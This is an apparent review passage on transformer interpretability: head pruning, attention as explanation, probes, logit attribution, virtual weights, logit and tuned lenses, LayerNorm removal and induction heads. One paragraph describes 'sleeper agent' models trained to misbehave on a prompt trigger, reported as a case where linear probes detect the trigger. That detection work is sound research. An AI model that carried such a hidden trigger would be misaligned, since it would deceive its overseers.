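Clark and colleagues measured how much grammar the heads captured together by training a probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads, along with ordinary word vectors. The probe correctly predicted the grammatical attachment of 77 per cent of words. The same kind of probe scored only 30 per cent when it used attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights, so most of the grammatical information in the attention weights must come from BERT's training.

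### Removing heads

If particular heads track grammar, removing them might harm the model's performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave every head a switch, $\xi_h$, that multiplies its output by 1 or 0. They used a large translation model and a BERT-base further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Switching off a single head usually made little difference. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, only eight significantly changed the translation score when switched off individually, and four of those changes were improvements. In BERT, keeping only the best head in any one layer lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, as long as the other layers stayed intact.

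The heads are less dispensable together. To remove them from all layers at once, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to each switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (2019) found that about 40 per cent of BERT's attention heads and 20 per cent of a translation model's could be removed without a noticeable loss in performance, starting with those ranked least important. Performance fell sharply when more were removed. Many heads are therefore redundant only while others remain to do similar work.

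Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share from a smaller translation model. They gave each of its 48 encoder heads a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on gates likely to stay open:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. With only 10 heads left, English-to-Russian translation lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the unpruned model.

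The heads that survived longest mostly had a recognisable function. Some attended to a neighbouring word, others followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All these functions were still present when 17 heads remained. This supports Clark and colleagues' decision to study specialised heads, although the evidence comes from a translation model rather than BERT.

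Voita and colleagues removed more heads than Michel and colleagues, but unlike them, they kept training the model during the removal. The remaining encoder heads could therefore take over lost functions, and some that had tracked position began to track grammar as well. The larger cuts thus don't show that most of the original heads were unused. Models trained from scratch with the same small number of heads also translated worse than the pruned ones, so extra heads may help during training even if the finished model doesn't need them.

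Recent theoretical work has tried to explain why heads can be both specialised and removable. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that roughly one head per hidden feature was enough in a simplified mathematical model, at least with modified versions of the softmax. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that splitting a fixed number of query and key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between the relations they represent, but that a head with too few dimensions can't represent a relation properly.

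### Does attention explain a prediction?

Many researchers also used attention weights to explain individual predictions. For example, they coloured the words of a film review by weight and presented the darkest as the reason for the model's prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions. Each model had a single attention layer on top, whose weights set how much each word's vector contributed to the prediction.

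If the weights explain the output, Jain and Wallace reasoned, very different weights should produce a different output. They kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for alternative weights $\alpha'$ as far as possible from the original weights $\alpha$. In simplified form, they solved:

$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) \le \epsilon$$

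JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance between the two outputs, equals the change in probability when there are two classes. For text classification, $\epsilon$ was 0.01.

"Attention is not Explanation" reports that attention weights could often be changed almost as much as possible with little effect on the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and an alternative set stressed "was", but both gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The weights also agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

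Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, and never showed that any model would produce them. An average film review in their data had 179 tokens, so many different weightings lead to the same single number. Several explanations may also be valid at once, so finding a second one would not necessarily refute the first.

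Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, although the imitators' attention usually could not move as far without changing the predictions. They then used each set of attention weights to guide a simpler network that processed every word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original attention had picked out useful words and the imitators' attention mostly had not, though on one of the four datasets the imitators' weights worked just as well.

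Jain and Wallace's search shows that knowing a model's prediction is not enough to tell which words it attended to, but it does not show that the model ignored the words with the highest weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results do not show that those words caused the prediction, either. Their paper distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes what the model did, and warned against treating attention as the one faithful account.

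Both papers tested networks with one attention layer, so their numbers do not carry over to BERT's 144 heads, but one of the problems does. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention is misleading because each word's vector already contains information from other words, which is also true in BERT after its first layer. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, not to explain particular predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended explaining predictions with saliency methods, which are designed to measure each input word's importance. But Barez and colleagues point out that different saliency methods can give different results for the same input and that gradients can highlight words the model is insensitive to.

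### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe with high accuracy may have learned the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammatical information, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

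They tested the idea on ELMo, a recurrent model from shortly before BERT. A linear probe and one with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, at 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. On the random labels they scored 71.2 and 92.8 per cent, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. The larger probe could memorise nearly any labelling, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

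*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels in control tasks are too unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always gets the same random label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but another test in the paper found it the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

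Even a perfectly selective probe would not show that the model uses the information. An early layer may compute something that no later layer reads. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured what happened to the model's word predictions. For a property with two values, a linear probe has a single direction $w$, and the removal subtracts the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it:

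$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The probe can no longer distinguish vectors changed in this way. The property may still be detectable along another direction, so the procedure trains a new probe and repeats the removal.

Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing, which removes a property from BERT's representations and measures how its predictions change. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT relied on the property for its predictions. They also used the method to re-examine the layer order that Tenney and colleagues had described. The method is not conclusive, because if the predictions stay the same, BERT may still have a second copy of the information elsewhere, and if they get worse, the removal may have damaged something else.

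Amnesic probing ablates a direction instead of a whole component. Activation patching can target the same direction by replacing only the part of an activation that lies along it with the corresponding part from another input. If the output shifts accordingly, the model uses information in that part of the activation. Researchers increasingly used probes to choose what to intervene on.

In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, as a way to compare layers and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that a model uses a property. They also don't take a failed probe as proof that the property is absent. By their definition, probing alone is not mechanistic interpretability.

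A probe can be useful for detection even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. The review describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear probe scored a triggered prompt higher than an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

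Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The study therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

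## The residual stream and layer normalisation

Researchers have to train a probe before they can use it to read information from a model's vectors, but they can also split GPT-2's final residual stream vector into its parts without any training. Each block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of terms that each come from a known component.

### Splitting a logit into shares

Let $h_i^{(\ell,k)}$ be the output of head $k$ in block $\ell$ at position $i$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ the output of that block's MLP. Chaining the update rules of GPT-2 small's twelve blocks gives the final vector:

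$$x_i^{12} = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} h_i^{(\ell,k)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} m_i^{(\ell)}$$

(The attention layers also add twelve constant bias vectors, left out here.) Ignore the final layer normalisation for now. The logit of a token $t$ is then the dot product of this vector with $u_t$, the token's row in the embedding table. Since the dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, every component $c$ has its own share of the logit:

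$$z_t = x_i^{12}\cdot u_t = \sum_{c} c\cdot u_t$$

Researchers call the share $c \cdot u_t$ the component's direct logit attribution. They replace $u_t$ with $u_a - u_b$ to find the component's share of the difference between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$.

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream, two heads and one MLP. The row for " French" is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the row for " English" is $(0, 1, 1)$.

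| Component | Output | Share of " French" | Share of " English" | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head A | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Head B | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| MLP | (1, 2, −1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | (4, 2, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The logit for " French" is 3 higher than the logit for " English", which makes " French" about 20 times as probable. Head A and the MLP contribute equally to this difference, and head B reduces it. In GPT-2 small, the same calculation ranks all 144 heads for a given prompt, and Wang and colleagues used it to find the heads that favour the right name.

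Direct logit attribution measures only what a component contributes directly to the output. An early head may contribute nothing directly and still be essential, because a later head needs the information it supplies. A large direct contribution can also be misleading. If a head adds a vector and a later layer adds its negative, the method assigns them strong, equal and opposite effects, even though the two vectors cancel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such a case in a four-layer transformer, where later components erase much of what a first-layer head wrote.

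Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had suggested why a model might do this. They described the residual stream as a communication channel in which information persists until a layer deletes it. Space in the channel is scarce, since the 36,864 neurons and 144 heads in GPT-2 small share 768 dimensions. In their own models, they saw neurons whose input and output weights pointed in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron detects a pattern in the stream and subtracts it, which may free the space for later layers.

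### Virtual weights and interference

Because the stream only carries sums, two components can interact directly even when many layers lie between them. Suppose a neuron adds $(2, 1, 0)$ to the stream for each unit of its activation, and a neuron several layers later reads the stream with input weights $(1, -1, 3)$. The dot product is $2 - 1 + 0 = 1$, so each unit of activation in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input by 1. Elhage and colleagues called these implied connections virtual weights. For whole layers, they are the entries of a matrix product:

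$$W_{virtual} = W_{out}^{(earlier)}\,W_{in}^{(later)}$$

Elhage and colleagues write the two matrices in the opposite order because they treat vectors as columns.

The simplest virtual weights connect the current token's embedding directly to the logits. This direct path receives no information about other tokens, so it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix $W_E$ at both ends of the path, and the product $W_E W_E^{\top}$ is symmetric. Apart from the effects of normalisation, the direct path therefore gives "Barack" after "Obama" the same score as "Obama" after "Barack", so other components have to account for the order.

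Virtual weights do not depend on any particular prompt, which makes it attractive to read a model's program from them. However, some are large only by accident, because training cannot adjust one without changing others. Between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, for example, 4.7 million parameters determine all 9.4 million virtual weights. Interference weights are virtual weights that connect meaningful components but are useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

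In August 2026 Turner and colleagues measured the virtual weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network of more interpretable features, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. There were 331 million, over 100 times the number of parameters.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" correctly. The direct path to the output ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first, but all three score "E" fairly highly, and "E" has the highest total when the scores are summed.

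To separate useful weights from accidents, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far its removal changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is:

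$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the activation of the source (1 when the current token is "IN", 0 otherwise) and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Under this formula, a large weight can have almost no effect. With the source present, a weight of 5 towards a token with probability 0.0001 contributes about 0.001, while a weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.3 contributes 0.42. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

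Large virtual weights were sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones led to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. A large virtual weight is therefore worth investigating, but a researcher has to check it against real text.

Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70 per cent of the weights while raising the loss by only 0.01, and 85 per cent while raising it by less than 0.1. Even then, about 50 million weights remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average. Removing interference therefore does not leave a program short enough to read, and the researchers suspect that the problem is the units they used, tokens and transcoder features. It is also unclear how well the proportions hold in deeper models, where measuring helpfulness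 would take far more computation.

### Reading the middle layers

Halfway through GPT-2, the residual stream is a partial sum with the same 768 dimensions as the final vector. A researcher can multiply it by the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LN}_f(x^{\ell})\,W_E^{\top}$$

This is the logit lens, a technique from 2020. If the invented model's components act in the order shown in the table, the lens gives " French" and " English" scores of 1 and 1 after the embeddings, 4 and 2 after head A, 3 and 2 after head B, and 6 and 3 at the end. In GPT-2 XL, the top guess often improves in recognisable steps from layer to layer. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top guess is "oreceptor", and later layers change it to "oregressive".

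In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails on several other models. With EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

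Even where the output looks sensible, the lens is biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many passages and compared each layer's averages with the final layer's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits. When the top token changes from one layer to the next, the model may have computed something new, or the lens's bias may have changed.

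The logit lens assumes that the remaining layers would add nothing, but they may add a sizeable vector on every input, and the final unembedding is trained with that vector present. The lens also assumes that a direction in the residual stream has the same meaning at every depth, but Belrose and colleagues found that activation statistics differ more between layers that are farther apart, often with a sharp change just before the end of the network.

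Their tuned lens corrects both problems by learning a translation for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ for the drift and a vector $b_\ell$ for the missing average:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LN}_f\big(x^{\ell}A_\ell + b_\ell\big)\,W_E^{\top}$$

The model stays frozen. Training starts from a translation that changes nothing and adjusts it for 250 steps to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. The tuned lens is thus a probe trained to match the model's own output instead of the right answer. This makes it less likely to learn facts that are not in the model, a weakness that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed in ordinary probes.

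Belrose and colleagues reported that the tuned lens gave consistently better predictions than the logit lens, with much less bias. They also tested whether the tuned lens used the same information as the model. Removing the directions that most influenced it also tended to change the model's output disproportionately.

Training the lens to match the final output can hide intermediate steps from researchers. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of the country where a landmark is located, the model may compute the country without outputting it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts that critics of the tuned lens found it tends to skip ahead to the final answer on such prompts.

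That criticism came from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which proposed a Jacobian lens instead. This lens replaces $A_\ell$ with the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final vector at the same or a later position, estimated from 1,000 prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word occurs in the prompt or the answer. Its readings were still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

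### Why normalisation spoils the sum

The shares in the invented example add up exactly because the example left out the layer normalisation before the unembedding. Most of this operation is harmless. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by a fixed matrix $C$, scaling by $\gamma$ is multiplication by another, and $\beta$ is a constant. Researchers can therefore fold all three into the weights $W$ that come next:

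$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,x\,W' + b', \qquad W' = C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W, \qquad b' = \beta W$$

The remaining step is division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which depends on the whole vector. Every component affects $\sigma$ and so changes the size of every other component's contribution. Later models with RMS normalisation do not subtract the mean, but they still divide by a similar quantity.

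Researchers usually work around this by running the model once, recording the scale $\sigma$, and treating it as a constant. A component's share of a logit is then $c \cdot u'_t / \sigma$, where $u'_t$ includes the folded weights, and the shares again add up to the actual logit, apart from the constant $b'_t$. Dividing every share by the same $\sigma$ does not change the ranking of components at one position. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that paths through different layers undergo different normalisations, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

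A frozen share also does not predict the effect of removing the component's output from the final vector. In the invented example, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the final vector $(4, 2, 1)$ has a standard deviation of about 1.25, so normalisation reduces the logit difference from 3 to 2.4. The last column below gives the drop in that difference when one output is removed from the sum and $\sigma$ is recomputed.

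| Component | Share with frozen scale | Direct effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Head B | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| MLP | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Removing the MLP happens to leave the standard deviation unchanged, so its two numbers agree. Removing head A leaves the vector $(2, 1, 1)$, whose standard deviation is only 0.47. The model then divides by a much smaller number, which enlarges what is left and makes up for most of the loss. For head B, even the sign is wrong. Using only three dimensions exaggerates the problem, because a single component makes up so much of the vector.

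### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they compared each attention head's share of the correct next token's logit, calculated with layer normalisation frozen, with the direct effect of removing the head on that logit. The average difference was 49 per cent of the size of the direct effect.

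This makes earlier attribution results much less certain wherever researchers treated a head's share of the logit as the effect of removing that head. The shares are still valid as a way of dividing up the logit the model actually produced. The error may be smaller for logit differences, because a change in scale that moves all logits by the same amount counts towards the 49 per cent but cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

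Baroni and colleagues then removed the source of the error by replacing $\sigma(x)$ with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes each normalisation a linear step. Replacing every normalisation at once damages the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement to let it adapt. They began with the MLPs, then moved to the attention layers, and replaced the final normalisation last. They also added a training penalty to keep the standard deviation similar at all positions, since a fixed divisor suits only vectors of similar size.

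The procedure worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. The losses below are for the Pile with passages removed if they contain tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Training steps | Original loss | Loss without normalisation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
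| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means that the altered GPT-2 XL gives the right token about 2.5 per cent less probability, on a geometric average, than the original does. Without the filter, its average loss on the Pile is 130, against 2.44 for the original, because it gives extremely high probability to wrong tokens in a few passages. Its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

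Longer training did not close the remaining gap, so normalisation seems to give a small, lasting benefit. Baroni and colleagues at first concluded that it "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a later version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they claimed only that these models can work without it once trained. Neither version shows that a large model could train from scratch without normalisation.

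In the altered GPT-2 small, which has no layer normalisation, frozen shares and direct effects agree exactly, as follows from the algebra. Attribution patching is a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. On 480 name-completion prompts, its estimates were no more accurate in the altered model. Many researchers had blamed layer normalisation for the method's errors, but this result leaves the model's other nonlinear steps as the likely cause.

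The altered models also showed which parts of GPT-2 had depended on normalisation. Earlier researchers had identified "confidence neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but raise or lower all logits by nearly the same amount. This has almost no direct effect on the probabilities, but the large vector that such a neuron adds increases $\sigma$, and dividing by a larger $\sigma$ shrinks the differences between logits. If $\sigma$ doubles, a logit difference of 2 shrinks to 1, and the favoured token goes from 7.4 times as probable as its rival to 2.7 times.

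Baroni and colleagues tested three of these neurons in GPT-2 medium by replacing each one's activation with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, was 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original. The three neurons' lost effect may not explain all of the overconfidence, and the researchers suspect that other components also handled inputs of varying size poorly.

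Removing normalisation also changed the residual stream at the first position in the text. In the original GPT-2 medium, its length there grows to about 3,600, nearly ten times that at other positions, and many heads direct much of their attention to the first position. Without normalisation, the length there stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 per cent, so its unusual length can't be the main reason heads attend to it. These differences limit the use of the altered models as stand-ins for GPT-2, because an exact attribution in one of them describes a network with similar but not identical internals.

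## Attention heads and induction

Elhage and colleagues described each attention head with two matrices and used them to work out how attention-only transformers with one or two layers make predictions. The two-layer models contained induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers disagree about how much of a larger model's behaviour these heads explain.

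### Two matrices per head

Ignoring biases and layer normalisation, position $i$ has the query $x_iW_Q$ and position $j$ has the key $x_jW_K$. Before the division by 8, their attention score is:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = (x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top} = x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_QW_K^{\top}$$

The values and the output matrix combine in the same way:

$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_VW_O$$

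$W_{QK}$, the QK circuit, sets where the head looks, and $W_{OV}$, the OV circuit, sets what it copies from there. In GPT-2 small, both are 768-by-768 matrices. Each is the product of a 768-by-64 and a 64-by-768 matrix, so its rank is at most 64. A head can therefore write to at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream. (In the column notation of Elhage and colleagues, the products are $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_OW_V$.)

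The products are easier to interpret than the four original matrices because different sets of those matrices can give a head identical behavior. For example, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $R$ and $W_K$ by $(R^{-1})^{\top}$ changes the queries and keys but leaves every score the same, so a single entry of a query has no fixed meaning.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the heads read only embeddings, so Elhage and colleagues could multiply the embeddings into both matrices. This gives two tables with a row and a column for every token. The first contains the attention score for each pair of tokens, and the second shows how attending to a token changes every logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

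Together the tables describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". The same head may also raise the logit of "bay" in "keep … at bay". But its attention depends only on the current word and the earlier word, and its effect on the logits depends only on the earlier word and the next word, so it must also raise the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights. Most heads in their one-layer models mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. Ten of 12 heads counted as copying heads under a test based on the eigenvalues of the second table.

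### How one head uses another's output

From the second layer on, a head can also read what earlier heads have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition joins two copying steps. If one head copies information from "France" to "and" and the next copies it from "and" to "speak", the pair acts like a single head that copies from "France" to "speak".

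The weights give an estimate of how strongly two heads compose. For K-composition, it is:

$$\frac{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(later)}\,\big(W_{OV}^{(earlier)}\big)^{\top}\big\rVert_F}{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(later)}\big\rVert_F\,\big\lVert W_{OV}^{(earlier)}\big\rVert_F}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is large when the later head's keys draw on the directions the earlier head writes to. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, the clearest case was K-composition between one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. Their original diagram showed almost no other composition, partly because of a software bug. In the corrected version, two of the second-layer heads also read from a head that attended to the last several tokens.

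### The induction mechanism step by step

Suppose the text is A B C A. If the pattern repeats, B comes next. An induction head at the last A therefore has to attend to B, the token that followed the earlier A.

A standard transformer needs at least two attention layers to continue the sequence "A B ... A" with B by looking back at the earlier pair. In the first layer, B's key depends only on B's embedding and position, so its attention score with the last A would be the same whatever came before B. A one-layer model can only learn from training that B often follows A. In a two-layer model, the first layer can add information about the preceding token to B's position.

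A previous-token head in the first layer copies the identity of token A to the position of the next token, B. Its queries and keys depend on position, and each query matches the key one position back, so the head attends from B to A. $W_{OV}$ then writes A's identity into B's residual stream, along different directions from those that hold B's own identity.

The induction head is in a later layer. At the last A, its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the key at B also represents A, and the two match. The value at B comes from B's own token, and $W_{OV}$ turns it into a higher logit for B. In the table, a match scores 6 after division by 8, and everything else scores 0.

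| Position | Token | Key (preceding token) | Score with query A | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | 0 | 0.002 | S |
| 1 | A | S | 0 | 0.002 | A |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 | B |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 | C |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 | A |

The start token has nothing before it, so at that position the previous-token head can only copy information from the start token itself. Induction does not depend on what the tokens mean, and it works even on random tokens.

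In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found this structure in the weights of a trained model with two attention layers of one head each. In the first layer, the largest scores linked each position to the one before it. In the second, they linked a token to positions where the first head had retrieved the same token.

GPT-2 can use a second mechanism because it adds position vectors to the residual stream. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of an earlier head that attends from the last A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift that position forward by one and attends to B. An induction head in GPT-2 therefore does not always depend on a previous-token head.

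### A sudden change early in training

Partly because the mechanism can vary, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's logit. Researchers usually measure the attention part with the prefix-matching score:

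$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the random sequence before it repeats. A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention on the correct token throughout the repetition.

Olsson and colleagues used the score to follow 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They also measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it receives more text. Their measure was the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period,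 and the loss curve showed a small bump. The one-layer model showed neither change.

Predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as induction would suggest. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Both changes could still have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

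$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}, \qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

Each head learns its own $s$. With this change, one layer is enough for induction, because B's key can contain A directly. One-layer models now showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

The strongest evidence came from small attention-only models, where almost all in-context learning disappeared when Olsson and colleagues ablated (removed) the induction heads. They considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where attention and MLP layers can produce in-context learning together. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models and had at most 15 saved checkpoints for each, so their evidence there was mainly correlational.

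Some heads in the largest model did more than copy. One that scored 0.85 on prefix matching also attended to the corresponding words in a translation between English, French and German. Another gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in an invented labelling task. These examples show that induction heads can contribute to more abstract tasks, but they don't show how much.

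"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts token 500 than token 50. This measure has a further weakness, which is that it leaves out gains made before token 50. After the jump early in training, the score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger model predicted far better at every position. The larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

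### When and why the heads form

Batch size and context length largely determine when induction heads appear, according to Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and estimated the number of training tokens at which the prefix-matching score begins to rise:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

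$B$ is the number of sequences in each training update and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 410 million for batches of 512. The larger batches need about 780 updates instead of 2,800, but each update uses 32 times as much text. Predictions correlated with observations at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

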